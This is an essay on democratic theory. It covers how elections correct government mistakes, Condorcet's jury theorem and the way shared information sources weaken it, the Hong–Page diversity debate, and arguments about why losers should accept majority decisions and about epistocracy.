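A pandemic or world recession makes a government's mistakes easier to notice in one respect, because it strikes many countries at once. Duch, Loewen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governing in the face of a global crisis* that people could compare their own government's handling of COVID-19 with that of other governments. In ordinary times voters have less evidence to judge by. In *Noisy Retrospection*, Dynes and Holbein compared American states run by Democrats with states run by Republicans and found no difference in the economy, schools, crime and many other outcomes within the few years between elections. Even a perfectly attentive voter who judged the parties by those outcomes would mostly be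 responding to random variation.

Voters respond to some things that governments control. Ahrens and Bandau, in *The electoral consequences of taxation in OECD countries*, found that tax policy affected election results in 30 rich countries between 1970 and 2020, and Matthieß (2020), in *Retrospective pledge voting*, argues that government parties do better in elections when they have kept more of their promises. But across more than 350 elections in many countries, governments whose policies had more public support did no better at the polls. Seven coordinated randomised trials in six countries also found that ordinary nonpartisan campaigns to inform voters about politicians' performance had no overall effect on voting.

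This evidence suggests that *q* is above one half for large, visible failures, and probably not far above it for ordinary differences between competent governments. Elections may still improve government in a way that the model misses. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2024) uses national elections around the world from 1946 to 2018 to compare countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with countries where the incumbent narrowly won. Chance largely settles such close races, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. In the study, countries did better on several measures after a change of government.

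Half the voters in these close races wanted to keep the incumbent, so the electorate was not picking out bad rulers. New governments may try harder, or old ones may grow stale. In a summary of an earlier version on the economics site VoxEU, the economists report that the economic gain also appears after less close elections. It does not seem to come from unusually weak incumbents either, because those whom a global oil shock had pushed into a close race performed no differently from others. If this holds up, even voters who judge badly do some good by changing the government now and then.

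### Mistakes that the loop misses

Some errors, most commonly slow ones, never produce a complaint that a government has to fear. In India, the feedback that prevented famine did much less about chronic hunger, which killed more people. Myhrvold-Hanssen observes that newspapers report a famine but hardly cover chronic hunger, because nothing about it changes from day to day. When he wrote, 53 per cent of Indian children under five were malnourished, after half a century of free elections. Jean Drèze and Sen had calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause more extra deaths every eight years than the whole Chinese famine.

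Voters also tend to reward governments more for repairing damage than for preventing it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. This gives a government that wants to be re-elected a reason to put off spending until after a disaster.

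A mistake can also become irreversible before enough people notice it. Canada allowed heavy fishing of the cod off Newfoundland through the 1980s, while some inshore fishermen warned that the stock was failing. Much of the industry wanted to keep fishing, and ministers cut the catch too little and too late. In 1992 the government closed the fishery, putting about 30,000 people out of work, and the closure lasted more than thirty years. Canada had elections, a free press and widespread public anger, but replacing ministers could not restore the stock.

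Other mistakes harm people who have no vote, such as civilians in a country that a democracy bombs, children, and people not yet born. Two of the famines Sen lists happened under the authority of an elected Parliament. Ireland in the 1840s sent 105 members to Westminster, out of more than 650, but hardly any of its poor could vote. In Bengal in 1943, the starving had no vote for the government in London. A Calcutta newspaper, *The Statesman*, published photographs of the dying that August and helped push officials into providing relief, but its readers could not threaten Churchill's government with defeat. British voters removed him in 1945 for other reasons.

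The last kind of mistake destroys the means of correction. In *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy* (Crooked Timber, 2013), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues against Knight and Johnson that citizens reviewing their institutions might decide that current dangers justify suspending democracy. Knight and Johnson value democratic review because they expect it to judge institutions better than experts do, so Vermeule does not see what they could say to an assembly that reached this conclusion after proper debate.

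They could answer that everyone in the argument accepts that the assembly may be wrong. If it hands the buses to private firms and regrets it, it can take them back, but if it suspends itself, it can no longer act on its regret, and the press and opposition that might have revealed the mistake may be gone as well. People who doubt their own judgement therefore have a stronger reason to refuse this change than to refuse any other. The assembly might reply that the suspension is temporary, but it would then have to rely on the rulers it has just freed from elections to end it.

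## Pooling the judgement of many voters

The benefit of elections depends partly on *q*, the chance that an electorate judges its rulers correctly. In ordinary elections, *q* is probably only a little above one half. In theory it could be much higher, because a majority vote can be right far more often than the individual voters. Condorcet proved this in 1785, in what is now called the jury theorem.

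The theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, as a jury chooses between conviction and acquittal. It assumes that one option is right regardless of how the group votes, and that each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing it, where *p* is greater than one half. It also assumes that the votes are independent, so one voter being right does not change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the chance of a right decision approaches certainty as the group grows.

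With an odd number of voters *n*, which rules out ties, the probability *M* that the majority is right is

*M* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Here *k* is the number of voters who get the answer right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If three voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.55³, or 0.166, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or 0.408. The majority is therefore right 57.5 per cent of the time, a little more often than any one of them. The advantage grows quickly as the number of voters increases.

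| Number of voters | Majority right if *p* = 0.51 | Majority right if *p* = 0.55 | Majority right if *p* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 53% | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 74% | more than 99.9% | less than 0.1% |
| 10,001 | 98% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

The last column applies the same arithmetic to voters who are wrong slightly more often than right. The majority in a large group of such voters is almost always wrong, and the group would do better to let one randomly chosen member decide.

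If Condorcet's conditions held in national elections, with *p* even slightly above one half, voters would hardly ever choose the worse of two governments. No real democracy has a record like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) suggests treating the prediction of infallible crowds as an argument against the theorem's premises. Some failures of the conditions weaken the result more than others.

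### Errors that point the same way

For a large electorate to choose well, it is enough that voters are right more often than not on average. Suppose nine voters in ten know nothing and toss a coin, while the tenth knows which option is better. The average voter is then right 55 per cent of the time. The coin tosses cancel out, and the informed tenth decides the election. Economists call this the miracle of aggregation.

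The economist Bryan Caplan (2007), in *The 4 Boneheaded Biases of Stupid Voters*, objects that pooling votes works only if voters' errors are random. If nine in ten voters are uninformed and choose the worse option 56 per cent of the time, while the rest always choose the better one, the average voter is right only 49.6 per cent of the time. In an electorate of a million, the worse option is then practically certain to win.

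Caplan's evidence in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that voters tend to err in the same direction comes from a 1996 survey that asked 250 economists with doctorates and 1,510 other Americans the same questions about the economy. The two groups differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions. Caplan sorts the public's mistakes into four biases. People underrate markets, underrate the benefits of dealing with foreigners, measure prosperity by employment instead of production, and think that economic conditions are bad and getting worse. Economists are better paid than most people and have safer jobs, which might explain their optimism, but Caplan found that most of the gap remained after he allowed for income, job security and ideology.

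Caplan thinks the errors persist because the people who make them suffer almost no consequences. A builder with false beliefs about concrete will lose money, but a voter can safely hold a comforting false belief about tariffs because a single vote almost never decides an election. Good intentions make matters worse. In his essay for Cato Unbound (2006), he argues that people vote for what they think is best for society rather than for their own material interests, so a mistake that most of them share can become policy.

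Caplan's test treats the economists' answers as correct, but economists can share errors too. Few of them expected imports from China to do lasting harm to American manufacturing towns, but David Autor and his co-authors later found that some of those towns had not recovered more than a decade after the imports arrived. Even so, the public is unlikely to have been right, and economists wrong, on most of the 34 questions.

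Another reply is that people can vote sensibly without knowing much if they rely on good cues. In 1988 Californians voted on five rival proposals for insurance reform, most of them long and technical. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed people as they left the polls. Those who knew little about the proposals, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much as well-informed people did. Party labels can help in the same way. But cues do not remove all errors. Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 if they had all been fully informed. He found that incumbents had done almost 5 percentage points better than they would have with such voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better, which is enough to decide a close election.

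Caplan concludes that Churchill's remark overlooks the fact that "governments vary in scope as well as form". He says the main alternative to majority rule in a democracy is the market, not dictatorship. This is a good reason to ask which decisions voters should make at all. But as Knight and Johnson point out, a market cannot decide which choices to leave to politics and which to markets. If voters decide, their bias against markets will affect the result, and if anyone else does, the public needs some way to remove them.

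### Voters who share a source

A cue that helps many voters also makes their votes less independent. If the insurance industry had supported a proposal that was good for drivers, everyone who voted against the industry's position would have made the same mistake.

Secret ballots do not make votes independent in the sense that the theorem requires, because people who have never met may have watched the same broadcasts and learned to think about politics in the same terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this makes their votes correlated. If one voter is right, the shared evidence was probably good, so other voters are probably right too, but if one is wrong, the evidence may have misled everybody.

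Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a jury sharing the same evidence grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding more jurors cannot raise it beyond that limit. The jurors see only the evidence, not the crime itself, and evidence can mislead even a perfect reasoner, as when an honest witness picks out the wrong man.

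For example, suppose the evidence points the right way in 80 per cent of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 70 per cent of the time. A single juror is right in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of cases. The second term covers jurors who misread misleading evidence and are right by accident. The table compares these jurors with independent jurors who are also right 62 per cent of the time.

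| Number of jurors | Majority right, independent jurors | Majority right, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

A larger jury is less likely to misread the evidence, but it cannot correct errors in the evidence itself. In October 2002, the US Congress authorised war against Iraq by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Most of the public also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Nearly everyone relied, directly or through the news, on the same few intelligence agencies. The agencies were wrong, and consulting more people who had the same information would not have corrected the error.

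A common source can have this effect without reaching everyone. Suppose voters are right 55 per cent of the time when they think for themselves, but a fifth of them copy one newspaper instead. When the newspaper is wrong, only 44 per cent of the votes are right (0.8 × 55), so a large electorate is wrong too, and when the newspaper is right, so is the electorate. An electorate of 1,001 would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time if all its members thought for themselves, but with this much copying it is about as reliable as the newspaper. In a very large electorate, this happens once more than one voter in eleven copies the same source, whether that is a newspaper, a party leader or an AI system.

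Having several independent sources of information protects a majority from error much better than having more voters does. If everyone copies the same newspaper, and it is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 70 per cent of the time, however many people vote. If voters divide evenly among eleven such papers that make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time.

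Theorists have tried to restore independence by asking how likely each voter is to be right given the shared evidence. Once the evidence is fixed, one person's vote gives no further information about another's. But then the competence condition fails, because voters with misleading evidence are usually wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem with a weaker condition that avoids this problem. Circumstances in which voters are right 60 per cent of the time must be at least as common as those in which they are right 40 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other pair of percentages that add up to 100. Larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but their reliability has a ceiling below 100 per cent. This version is the most plausible for politics, because it favours large electorates without implying that they are infallible.

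Even this version assumes that everyone is equally competent. Three experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time will have a correct majority 90 per cent of the time. If 98 people who are right 51 per cent of the time join them, the majority is right only about 65 per cent of the time. About 4,000 of these less competent people would be as reliable as the three experts if they voted independently, but if they relied on a common source, even a much larger group might not match the experts. The experts' advantage is an argument for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, but only if people can agree on who the experts are, and a test such as a university degree may pick out the wrong ones.

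### Disputes about values

A defendant either committed the crime or did not, but many political disputes are not about a fact of this kind. There is a correct answer to whether a higher inheritance tax would raise more money, even if nobody knows it yet, but there may be none to whether parents should be free to leave a fortune to their children. If there is none, the jury theorem doesn't apply, because no voter can be right more often than not. The vote then shows only which side has more supporters, and majority rule on such questions needs a different defence, such as Briffault's idea of justice or Przeworski's argument about peace.

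This limit is less severe than it may seem, because the theorem only requires a right answer that exists before the vote and doesn't depend on it, not an eternal moral truth. If nearly everyone in a country agrees that the government should prevent famine and keep people in work, voters can be right or wrong about which party would do it better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the real difficulty is often that the question is ambiguous. In a presidential election, some people may be voting for the candidate who would best serve the public good and others for the one who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. These voters are answering different questions, so adding up their votes does not produce a more reliable answer to either.

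Politics also often involves more than two options, and Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose Ann prefers budget A to B and B to C, Ben prefers B to C and C to A, and Cath prefers C to A and A to B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The political scientist William Riker concluded that elections cannot reveal a popular will and that their value lies in letting voters remove governments, which is close to Popper's view. But cycles seem to be uncommon in practice, perhaps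 because they cannot arise when voters all place the options on the same left-to-right scale and prefer those nearest their own position.

### Diversity and ability

Condorcet's voters choose between options that someone else has given them. Groups also have to think of the options, and Hong and Page's (2004) claim about this task, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, has been very influential among democratic theorists.

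In their simulation, problem solvers look for high values on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every solver has three different numbers between 1 and 12, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. A solver with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 checks the positions one, four and eleven steps ahead, in that order, moves whenever the new value is higher, and stops when none of the three steps helps. Team members take turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck, until nobody can find a higher value.

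Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability" after comparing a team of the ten solvers who did best alone with a team of ten picked at random. Over 50 trials, the best performers averaged 92.56 as a team and the random solvers averaged 94.53. The gap widened when solvers could look up to 20 steps ahead, with averages of 93.52 and 96.08. The best performers used similar step sizes and got stuck in the same places, while a random team usually included somebody who could move on.

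They also proved a theorem that they thought explained the result. It assumes that no solver always finds the best solution, that whenever one gets stuck another can improve on the result, and that there is a single best solver. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will almost certainly beat a group of the same size containing the best performers from a much larger draw.

Hélène Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, built a defence of democracy on this work. She argues that democracies deliberate to find solutions, then vote to choose among them. In deliberation, differences in how people think matter more than ability. In voting they matter as much as ability, because people who predict from different models tend to make different mistakes. The easiest way to get people who think differently is to include more people, so she concludes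 that the size of the group matters more than the ability of its members. Millions of people cannot hold a discussion together, so she would have representatives do it, preferably chosen by lot rather than by election.

Her main example is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one doubtful juror starts a discussion that leads the others from a mistaken guilty verdict to a unanimous acquittal. The film illustrates what deliberation can do, but because the story is fictional, it is weak evidence that real deliberation would succeed.

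Landemore makes a much stronger claim than the one Churchill repeated. She expects the many to make better decisions than any small group that could be picked in advance. She accepts that a majority would do worse than a single randomly chosen citizen if voters shared errors of the kind Caplan describes, but she thinks such errors are implausible in a liberal society that encourages dissent. This answer is weak, because Caplan's survey found them in just such a society.

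### The mathematicians' objections

Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* showed that Hong and Page's theorem was false as stated. It lacked the requirement that every solution have a different value. Without that requirement, solvers can move back and forth between two equally good solutions and never reach a better one. The mistake is easy to fix, but Thompson's more serious complaint is that the corrected theorem is trivial.

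She explains this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. If you throw the die fifty times, you will almost certainly get every face at least once, so the random group of fifty includes every kind of solver. If you throw it 10,000 times and keep the best fifty, they will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver, who will have come up well over fifty times. In the model, copies search in the same way, so fifty of them do no better than one. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers together, whose success its assumptions guarantee, with a single solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. Page had written that the result was true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true". The corrected theorem is true in that sense, but nothing follows from it about how to choose twenty people from a thousand applicants, or whom to include in an assembly.

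The simulation does not depend on the theorem. Thompson reproduced its results but credited them to randomness, which often improves computer algorithms. When she chose teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random team. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the measure was at fault. Teams whose numbers covered as much of the available range as possible beat the random teams, so variety does help. Grim, Singer and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with teams of nine on 1,000 random rings, and the random team won 97.6 per cent of the time. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he values her discussion of randomness.

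But Grim and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the kind of problem. On a completely random ring, a solver who does well has been lucky and will probably do no better than anyone else on the next ring. That is a poor model of expertise, since a good engineer can usually solve next year's problems too. When the researchers made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring positions had similar values, the same solvers did well consistently. Beyond a moderate degree of smoothness, teams of the best performers narrowly beat random teams. Random teams regained the lead when solvers had a wider range of numbers to draw on.

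Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticises Landemore. He points out that under the theorem's assumptions a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the best solution. Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely ends in unanimity, so at least one of the assumptions must be false of real assemblies. Romaniega then proves a rival theorem, which allows disagreement and excludes copies of the same member, in which the abler group beats the more diverse one. He argues that her reasoning, once corrected, would favour excluding people below some level of ability.

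That conclusion is no better supported than Landemore's, because Romaniega's theorem also gets its result from its assumptions, and he does not claim that it describes any society. Since the two theorems are of the same kind and reach opposite conclusions, there is good reason to leave both out of the argument about democracy. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's simulations give no reliable evidence of when.

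Studies of group decisions do not settle the matter either. According to the survey of earlier work in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, while ability usually matters more when they solve hard technical problems. *The more the merrier?* reports an experiment suggesting that large groups may do worse on complex problems whose right answers are hard to demonstrate. Much of politics involves problems of this kind.

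One part of Landemore's case doesn't depend on the mathematics. Nobody knows which problems a country will face in ten years or whose knowledge it will need, so a rule that excludes people now may exclude the ones who would have noticed the next mistake. The South Asian forestry groups that left out women made this error. The argument supports including people who know different things, but it gives much less reason to think that a million voters are wiser than a thousand, particularly if they all get their news from the same place.

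### Where majorities are most reliable

The jury theorem applies best when voters want the same thing, have two options and have evidence of their own. Deciding whether a government has failed badly comes close to meeting these conditions. In a depression, people know whether they or their neighbours have lost their jobs and which local shops have closed. A bad government can keep some of this out of the newspapers, but the people affected still know. Voters may blame the wrong person, as Achen and Bartels warn, but their evidence of the failure itself comes from millions of places.

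Choosing between two plans for reforming corporate tax is nearly the opposite case. Hardly anyone has direct experience of it, most people take their views from a few politicians and commentators, and part of the dispute is about who ought to pay. A large majority for one plan may mean only that its supporters had the more persuasive spokesman. The theorem therefore supports letting voters dismiss governments more strongly than it supports letting them settle policy details by referendum.

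The argument from pooled judgement also gives voters a reason to care who owns the newspapers. When a government's allies buy up most of the press, as Orbán's did in Hungary, every citizen can still vote and the count may be honest. But if enough people rely on one source, the majority's judgement becomes about as reliable as that source, whose owners have already decided that the government should stay in office.

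## Why the losing side should accept the result

In 1983 Irish voters put a ban on abortion into their constitution by 66.9 per cent to 33.1. In 2018 they removed it by 66.4 per cent to 33.6, so each side has now lost by about two to one. Many of the losers in 1983 believed the ban would endanger women's lives, and many of the losers in 2018 believed its removal would let doctors kill children. Majorities of nearly the same size had gone both ways, so neither group had to conclude from the count that it was mistaken.

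On Przeworski's account, a losing voter will do better by waiting for the next vote than by fighting, but this gives her no reason to obey a law she could safely break. Philosophers have looked for a stronger reason, one that would make the decision legitimate, so that even people who think it mistaken ought to accept and obey it.

Rousseau argued that losing a vote proves a citizen wrong about what the people as a whole really will. In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority* (1997), the philosopher David Estlund objects that this asks her to give up her moral judgement as well as obey, and no reasonable citizen has to give up that judgement. She may obey the law and still think it wrong.

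The philosopher Richard Wollheim saw a paradox in democracy. A citizen who votes against a policy believes that it ought not to become law, but she also believes that it ought to, because the majority chose it. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) replies that the paradox is not specific to democracy. It arises for anyone who has a view about what should happen and a view about who should decide. We may think that a stranger on the bus would judge better than a parent whether to punish a child, and still think that the decision belongs to the parent.

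### An equal share in the decision

Waldron's answer begins with the need for a decision. A country needs a common law on abortion, whereas people can disagree forever about the meaning of *Hamlet* because nobody needs a common answer. He assumes that citizens care about rights and disagree about them in good faith. A rule that the majority's decision stands unless it violates rights would not settle their dispute, because they disagree about whether it does. They need a procedure that people on both sides can accept before they know who will win.

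Waldron imagines an outvoted citizen asking why some five hundred legislators should settle a question about her rights, and why the ones who agreed with her did not count for more. The answer to the first question is that she had the same part as everyone else in electing them. The answer to the second is that majority voting gives each person the most say possible if everyone is to have an equal say. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber 2002) quotes an earlier book in which Waldron called majority voting "a respectful procedure".

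A theorem Kenneth May proved in 1952 supports part of the case for accepting the result. It shows that, with two options, majority rule is the only method that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie.

The hardest objection for Waldron is that people disagree about procedures too. If disagreement about abortion is a reason to stop arguing and turn to a procedure, disagreement about procedures seems to be a reason to turn to yet another procedure, and so on without end. Waldron replies that a society has to design some procedure, so it must weigh the reasons for and against each one even if people dispute them. This is right, but it shows the loser only that somebody had to decide somehow, and bishops or judges could have done that too. To prefer majority voting, she must already care about having an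 equal say.

### Equality that people can see

Thomas Christiano, another political philosopher, tries to explain why she should care. He starts from the principle that justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally. People disagree about what their interests are, and they tend to mistake what suits them for what is fair. According to a reviewer of *The Constitution of Equality*, the book that sets out his theory, Christiano therefore holds that justice must be seen to be done.

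Even if a panel of wise and kind people passed laws that served everyone equally, an ordinary citizen could not check that the laws did so. She would notice that the laws fitted the panel's view of the world, and that the panel had given no weight to her own view of her interests. But anyone can check that every adult had one vote, so Christiano thinks that only an equal say lets people see that their society treats them as equals. A loser who breaks the law because she thinks it unjust puts her judgement above everyone else's and publicly treats them as inferiors.

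Christiano's theory has the advantage of limiting the majority without adding a separate principle. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, he derives democracy, liberal rights and an economic minimum from the same idea of public equality. Ten, in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, lists the rights as freedom of conscience, private pursuits, association and expression. A majority that abolished these rights would undermine the public equality that gives it its authority.

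The argument works only if an equal vote is clearer evidence of equal treatment than anything else a government does, and some citizens will not see it that way. Irish Travellers, a traditionally nomadic people, make up less than 1 per cent of Ireland's population. A Traveller can see that she has one vote and that no party needs it. Reasonable people can disagree about whether counting her vote treats her as an equal, just as they can about abortion. Christiano can fairly say that taking the vote away would make things worse, but this shows only that an equal vote is necessary for equal treatment, not that it is enough.

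### Nobody's inferior

In *Rule Over None II* (2014), Niko Kolodny rejects most of the usual defences of democracy, including the claims that its value lies in giving people what they want, making them self-governing or offering them worthwhile civic activity. The claim about self-government is especially hard to believe in a country of millions, where a single vote almost never changes the outcome.

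Kolodny (2023) argues in *The Pecking Order* that democracy matters because people have a complaint against being anyone's inferior. A tenant who depends on a lord's goodwill has this complaint even if the lord is generous. People cannot easily escape the laws of their country, so those with more power over the laws stand above those with less. If everyone has an equal opportunity to influence the laws, the outvoted citizen has to obey a decision she dislikes, but she is no one's inferior. Viehoff (2014) argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that someone who disobeys a democratic law fails to respect the equality of the people who made it with her.

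Critics doubt that unequal power always makes people unequal in this sense. *Democracy and Social Equality* argues that political and social inequality are connected only contingently. A magistrate's neighbours need not look up to her in the street just because she can fine them, and equal votes have not ended caste in India. Representation also raises a difficulty, because a minister has far more power than any voter. Kolodny can answer that voters lend her the power and can take it back. But Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, doubts that Kolodny's defence of representative democracy is decisive, and thinks egalitarians should consider other ways of reducing the threat of hierarchy.

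### Why not toss a coin?

Another way is to leave decisions to chance. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, uses this to test any theory that relies on fairness alone. A coin toss gives everyone equal influence, since nobody has any. It makes nobody subordinate to anyone else, and everyone can see the result. It would also have saved Ireland the cost of two campaigns. Yet hardly anyone on either side would have thought it a proper way to decide the law on abortion.

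Waldron gives a good reason not to decide by coin flip. He wants each opinion to have as much weight as equality allows, and a coin flip gives opinions no weight at all. His argument works less well against a lottery in which officials draw one ballot at random and enact whatever it says. Every voter has the same chance of deciding, and each extra supporter makes an option more likely to win. May's theorem does not exclude this method, because it covers only methods that don't involve chance.

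The table compares the three procedures over ten separate decisions in which the same 70 per cent of voters always disagree with the same 30 per cent. The last column uses a different example, with 1,001 independent voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time.

| Procedure | Voters who get their way, on average | Decisions the minority wins, out of ten | Chance of choosing the better option |
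|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70% | 0 | more than 99.9% |
| One ballot drawn at random | 58% | 3 on average | 55% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 5 on average | 50% |

The minority could reasonably call the random ballot fairer than majority voting, but it wastes whatever voters know collectively and gives dangerous proposals a real chance. If one voter in fifty wants to expel all immigrants and the question comes up every year, the proposal has about a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in fifty years (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

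Estlund concludes that we want a procedure to take account of people's views because we expect those views to be at least somewhat intelligent. He thinks people can have a duty to obey even a mistaken decision, since otherwise they would have no duty to obey the many laws that are bound to be wrong. By his 1997 account, a decision is legitimate if the procedure is fair and if one can argue, in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept, that the procedure does better than chance and better than the alternatives. He compares this to a jury trial. A jailer should hold a prisoner convicted in a proper trial, even if the jailer privately doubts the verdict, but would not have the same reason to if the court had tossed a coin.

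This theory depends on whether democracies choose correct policies more often than chance would. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* argues that real ones do no better than a coin flip. The evidence on voters' judgement gives that claim some support where policy is complicated, but not where failures are large and visible. The second kind of case matters more for Estlund, whose book asks above all whether democracies avoid disasters such as famine and economic collapse. Their record on famine is good. But if citizens should care how good the decisions are, they should also ask whether another procedure would produce better ones than equal voting does.

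### The right to a competent electorate

Epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, is the most obvious alternative to democracy. Its best-known living defender is the philosopher Jason Brennan. He told the Vox journalist Sean Illing that he is a fan of democracy much as he is a fan of the band Iron Maiden, which he thinks has made quite a few terrible albums.

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, asks readers to imagine three juries. One ignores the evidence, one decides by wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and one convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He argues that it would be wrong to enforce their verdicts, even correct ones, and that a defendant would not care that the same jurors had judged other cases well. He infers a competence principle, that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through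 decisions made incompetently or in a morally unreasonable way. He concludes that universal suffrage is unjust because elections have these effects, the losers cannot opt out of them, and many voters resemble the three juries.

Voter ignorance is a powerful argument against the outvoted citizen's duty to accept the result. She may be able to accept losing to people who thought about the question and disagreed with her, but it is harder to accept losing to people who had no idea what they were voting on.

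Estlund agrees that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others which these are. He denies that this knowledge entitles them to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that the justification for giving someone power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, which excludes views that are, for example, mad or vicious. People with reasonable but mistaken beliefs can therefore veto a justification, though Nazis cannot. Even if the Pope has direct access to God, a state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund told Caplan that extra votes for economists or graduates would fail this test, because it is reasonable, given history, to doubt that such people would rule for everyone's good.

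Brennan replies that he makes nobody boss and claims only that incompetent people should not be bosses. This distinction is weak, because taking the vote from some people gives the rest more power over them. If a hundred people have one vote each and forty lose theirs, each remaining voter's share of power rises from a hundredth to a sixtieth, and the forty are subject to people over whom they have no power. The sixty still owe the forty an explanation of why the line between competent and incompetent falls where it does.

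Brennan has a better reply. Even if Estlund is right that no test of competence could satisfy every reasonable person, the same is true of the voting age, which excludes some well-informed seventeen-year-olds while admitting David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan. Few people think this a terrible injustice, but enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries is one. So if universal suffrage resembles the juries and a test resembles the voting age, the test is the lesser injustice. But everyone starts below the voting age and nearly everyone reaches it, so it treats people equally over a lifetime, whereas a test could exclude the same people at every election. Brennan points out that they could study for it, but that is much easier for someone with a quiet office job than for someone with two jobs and three children.

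### Who sets the test

A written test is only one form of epistocracy. Brennan (2020), in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, ranks six forms of epistocracy and two kinds of democracy by how little extra power they give to already advantaged groups, such as the rich.

| Rank | System | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enlightened preference voting | Everyone votes, and statisticians estimate what the same public would have chosen if fully informed |
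| 2 | Enfranchisement lottery | Citizens drawn at random may vote after training |
| 3 | Democracy with compulsory voting | Everyone has one vote and must use it |
| 4 | Democracy with voluntary voting | Everyone has one vote |
| 5 | Values-only voting | Citizens choose the aims, and experts choose the means |
| 6 | Epistocratic veto | An elected legislature makes laws, and a body of experts can block them |
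| 7 | Plural voting | Everyone votes, and more knowledgeable citizens have extra votes |
| 8 | Restricted suffrage | Only people who show that they are competent may vote |

Restricted suffrage, which he defended in 2011, comes last. Britain had a mild version of plural voting until 1948, when Attlee's government abolished graduates' second vote in university constituencies. Churchill's party promised in 1950 to restore it but never did.

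Whoever writes a test for voters can use it to choose the winner. Officials in the American South used literacy tests, along with threats and violence, to keep Black citizens from voting. In early 1965, fewer than 7 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote. That August, Congress suspended the tests and authorised federal officials to register voters, and by 1967 the figure was about 60 per cent. Brennan admits that a governing party or an interest group might take control of the test, and that the countries that most need a good test are the least likely to run one well. He hopes that citizens would watch it closely, and proposes trying it first in one fairly uncorrupt American state.

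A trial of a new electorate would need some way to show that it had chosen better, and people disagree about what "better" means. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens cannot simply defer to experts, because either they cannot identify experts reliably enough to have reason to obey them, or different citizens have reason to trust different experts.

In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens question whether people who pass a test would vote better, even if knowledge always helps. They compare knowledge with statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because those at high risk are the ones who take them. Similarly, the circumstances that lead people to acquire political knowledge may also lead them to vote worse in other ways.

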